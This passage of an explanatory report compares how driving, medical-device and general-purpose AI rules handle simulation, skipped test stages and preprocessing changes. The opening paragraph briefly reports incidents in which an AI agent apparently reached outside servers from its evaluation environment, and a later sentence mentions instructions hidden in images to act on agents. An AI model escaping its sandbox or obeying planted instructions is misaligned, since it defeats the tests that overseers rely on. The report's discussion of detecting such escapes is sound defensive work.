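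Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, only six of which were involved. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six. Checking the test environment's connections would have been far easier. Before starting the agent, an evaluator can run a harmless program there that tries to contact an outside server by every available route, and cancel the test if any attempt succeeds.

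## What do regulators and standards require of tests that leave stages out?

The comparisons in the last section take time and money, and a developer can skip them unless a regulator requires them. For each set of rules, we can ask whether the developer must test the configuration it will deploy, whether simulation may replace physical tests, and what evidence must support the simulator. The rules on driving, medical devices and general-purpose AI seldom address preprocessing directly, so the answers mostly come from broader requirements for test environments, documentation and software changes.

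### Which driving rules are in force?

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs official permission, called type approval, to sell vehicles of a given design. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the binding rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission (2026) amended it in March 2026, adding specifications for automated valet parking.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. The same rules now exist under two treaties, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in a 1958 agreement adopted them as UN Regulation 185, and a car approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

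News reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after adoption, but a UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The testing company Foretellix also gives January 2027 for Regulation 185, so that regulation probably wasn't in force yet in December 2026.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the version under the 1998 agreement entered that treaty's registry on the day of the vote. Entry in the registry doesn't make it American law, because each country then starts its own process and may conclude that it can't adopt the text, as *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they have no type approval to amend when something changes.

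### Can simulation replace the road?

The UN rules require manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, but allow them a lot of freedom in how they combine these methods. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring after release, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

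An assessor can run confirmatory tests to check that argument. A June 2026 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs clarifies that the detailed provisions on track testing apply when an assessor conducts or requires a track test, which implies that some approvals won't include one. Guidance proposed by the European Commission would allow virtual confirmatory tests if they stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. That proposal isn't binding, and the draft guidance document for the UN rules adds no new obligations.

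The EU regulation also combines the two kinds of evidence. The approval certificate must identify a test report and the technical service that ran the tests. For the simulations, the authority may audit the manufacturer by assessing its documents, conducting physical tests, or both.

Neither text seems to require a manufacturer to repeat every simulated scenario with real sensors. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph of Regulation 185 that has assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough situations. (Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage, so it has an interest in emphasising the requirement.)

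Scenario coverage doesn't necessarily reveal that a test skipped a stage. Suppose a manufacturer simulates a cyclist in fog but gives the planner the cyclist's true position. The scenario counts towards coverage of fog, although the test used no camera images. An assessor could still object, because under another paragraph that Foretellix quotes, assessors consider the tests' relevance as well as their coverage. The June amendment should help too, since it requires manufacturers to document each simulation toolchain's scope and limitations. For this simulator, those limitations include being unable to show how the car sees in fog.

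The UN rules on driver-control assistance, which cover less automated cars whose drivers remain responsible, have one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual tools. Officials are still discussing whether other vehicle regulations should allow virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones. Open issues include levels of credibility, uncertainty and safety margins.

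### What evidence does a sensor model need?

The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to quantify uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure. The manufacturer must also aim to separate uncertainty due to random variation from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, as only the latter can be reduced with more data.

These duties would apply to a perception error model if the safety argument depends on it. Suppose a manufacturer builds one from recordings in which the camera software missed 12 of 400 pedestrians. The estimated miss rate is 3%, but if the observations are independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 5%. The manufacturer has to document a range like this, and it would make sense to repeat the simulations with a miss rate of 5%.

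Uncertainty about the structure can matter far more. In the earlier example of 20 missed images in a row, the risk depended mainly on whether the misses came in runs, which a confidence interval on the miss rate wouldn't show. The regulation calls for a quantitative estimate of the uncertainty from modelling assumptions, and suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. To do this properly, a manufacturer would have to simulate both misses that come in runs and misses that are scattered.

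These clauses don't set a maximum for any of the uncertainties, so a manufacturer can comply with them and still have a poor simulator. The authority has to judge whether the simulator is good enough.

The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook", delivers it with the corresponding simulator release, and maintains it for as long as the simulator is in use. Voluntary standards add some detail. A final-draft ISO standard covers the assessment of whole virtual test environments but excludes the validation of individual sensor models. *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026), from the British industry association TechWorks, covers that validation and treats a sensor model's credibility as specific to the simulator in which it runs.

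The EU rules also include a check after release. Every year, the manufacturer has to report on the system's safety on the road and demonstrate that it has found no inconsistencies with the performance assessed before sale. This comes close to a legal duty to check whether the test results carried over. It works only for failures common enough to appear in a year of driving, though, and by then the cars are already on the road. (The manufacturer should also notify the authority of any preprocessing of data, but this refers to the data in the report and not to what the car's software does to its camera images.)

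### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as well as physical devices. Since February 2026, its binding quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, under which manufacturers validate a design on representative product, such as initial production units or their equivalents. For software that reads scans, this favours testing the version that hospitals will run, including its preprocessing. A manufacturer could still argue that a research version with different image-loading code is equivalent, but would need evidence.

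Simulation can replace some physical tests. In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of automatic, closed-loop insulin control. The simulator, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova, models the glucose sensor's errors. It did not replace the later trials in people.

The FDA's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) bases the evidence a simulation needs on how much a decision depends on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that supports a large clinical trial therefore needs less evidence than one that replaces the trial. The guidance isn't binding, and it covers models based on physics or physiology but not standalone machine-learning models. A developer who tests a tumour detector on scans generated by a neural network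 can use its reasoning but can't claim to have followed it.

The FDA addressed preprocessing more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that developers describe the input data and any processing applied to them, such as normalisation, and test on data representative of the intended patients and the equipment used to collect the data. Under that advice, the Michigan researchers' test on their research database would not have been enough unless they also explained how the live data differed.

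### General-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act places its strictest testing duty for general-purpose AI on providers of the most capable models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The duty concerns the model, so a provider could satisfy the wording without testing each app that contains it. However, the provider's documentation must describe, where applicable, how the system's software components feed into one another.

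Providers can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to evaluations that match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it equivalent tools and surrounding software, and that draw out as much from the model as a capable misuser could. They also commit to evaluating whether safeguards work and how someone might circumvent them. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists, so that they can test the model both with and without them.

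Simulations are an accepted method under the Code, along with benchmarks, red-teaming and studies with human participants. Signatories must ensure external validity, meaning that results are evidence about behaviour outside the test, but the Code has nothing as detailed as the EU's uncertainty requirements for driving simulators. A company that used a language model to imitate email servers and websites would have to decide for itself how to show that the imitation was good enough.

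No US federal law requires comparable tests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers can choose which tools and filters to include in the tests, as long as they follow their own framework. Britain has no equivalent law, and AISI tests models by agreement with the companies.

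### A supplier changes the image-resizing library

Suppose a supplier replaces the library that shrinks images before a neural network receives them. Average accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but the network now misses many more small objects. The table shows what the rules would then require for a car and a general-purpose model in the EU and for a medical device in the United States.

| Product | What the rules require | What they leave to judgement |
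|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Report the change if it affects what the approval documents record | Whether the authority needs new tests |
| Scan-reading device | Review the change and validate it as appropriate before release; make a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Whether the effect could be significant |
| General-purpose model | Keep the technical documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risks | Whether the change is big enough for new evaluations |

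For the car, the EU's general law on type approval requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of any change to the recorded details. These include the identification of the driving software, so even a new version number may require notice. The authority then decides whether the existing approval remains valid, needs further tests or must be replaced.

Repeating the old simulations could give false assurance here. If the simulator supplies true object positions, the results will be identical to those from before the change, because no image passes through the new library. A perception error model fitted to the old detector would also give the same results. The duty to deliver a handbook with each simulator release wouldn't help, because the simulator hasn't changed. An assessor who had read a clear statement of the simulator's limits would know that the repeated pass was no evidence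 about the new library, and could ask for recorded images processed with both libraries.

The UN rules may become clearer on this point. In May 2026, the experts working on them still listed system updates and thresholds as topics for later work.

The medical device's manufacturer first decides whether the change needs a new submission to the FDA. If it concludes that the change couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it records its reasons and doesn't need to submit. A drop of half a point might seem to justify that conclusion, even if nearly all the newly missed cases are small tumours. A manufacturer that expects to change its image processing can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without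 a new submission.

For the general-purpose model, the change would probably not lead to new evaluations under the Code. Signatories update their risk reports when something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as access to new tools or a different kind of integration. The Code focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so an assistant's failure to read the dose on a box of painkillers would normally fall outside it. But a library that preserved more detail could make tiny text readable, and attackers could use such text to hide instructions in pictures, which might matter for an agent with access to sensitive systems.

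None of these texts prescribes paired runs, and none appears to set a limit on how far a model's outputs may change after a preprocessing update or on the risk of false clearance. A manufacturer that does paired runs anyway has to choose its own pass mark.

The manufacturer also has to learn about the change. A supplier may regard a new resizing library as routine maintenance and not mention it. In October 2026, British officials circulated initial considerations on approving driving systems as separate technical units under Regulation 185, which would divide responsibility between suppliers and vehicle manufacturers. Even with such an approval, a manufacturer would be wise to require suppliers by contract to report any change to what the network receives, however minor.
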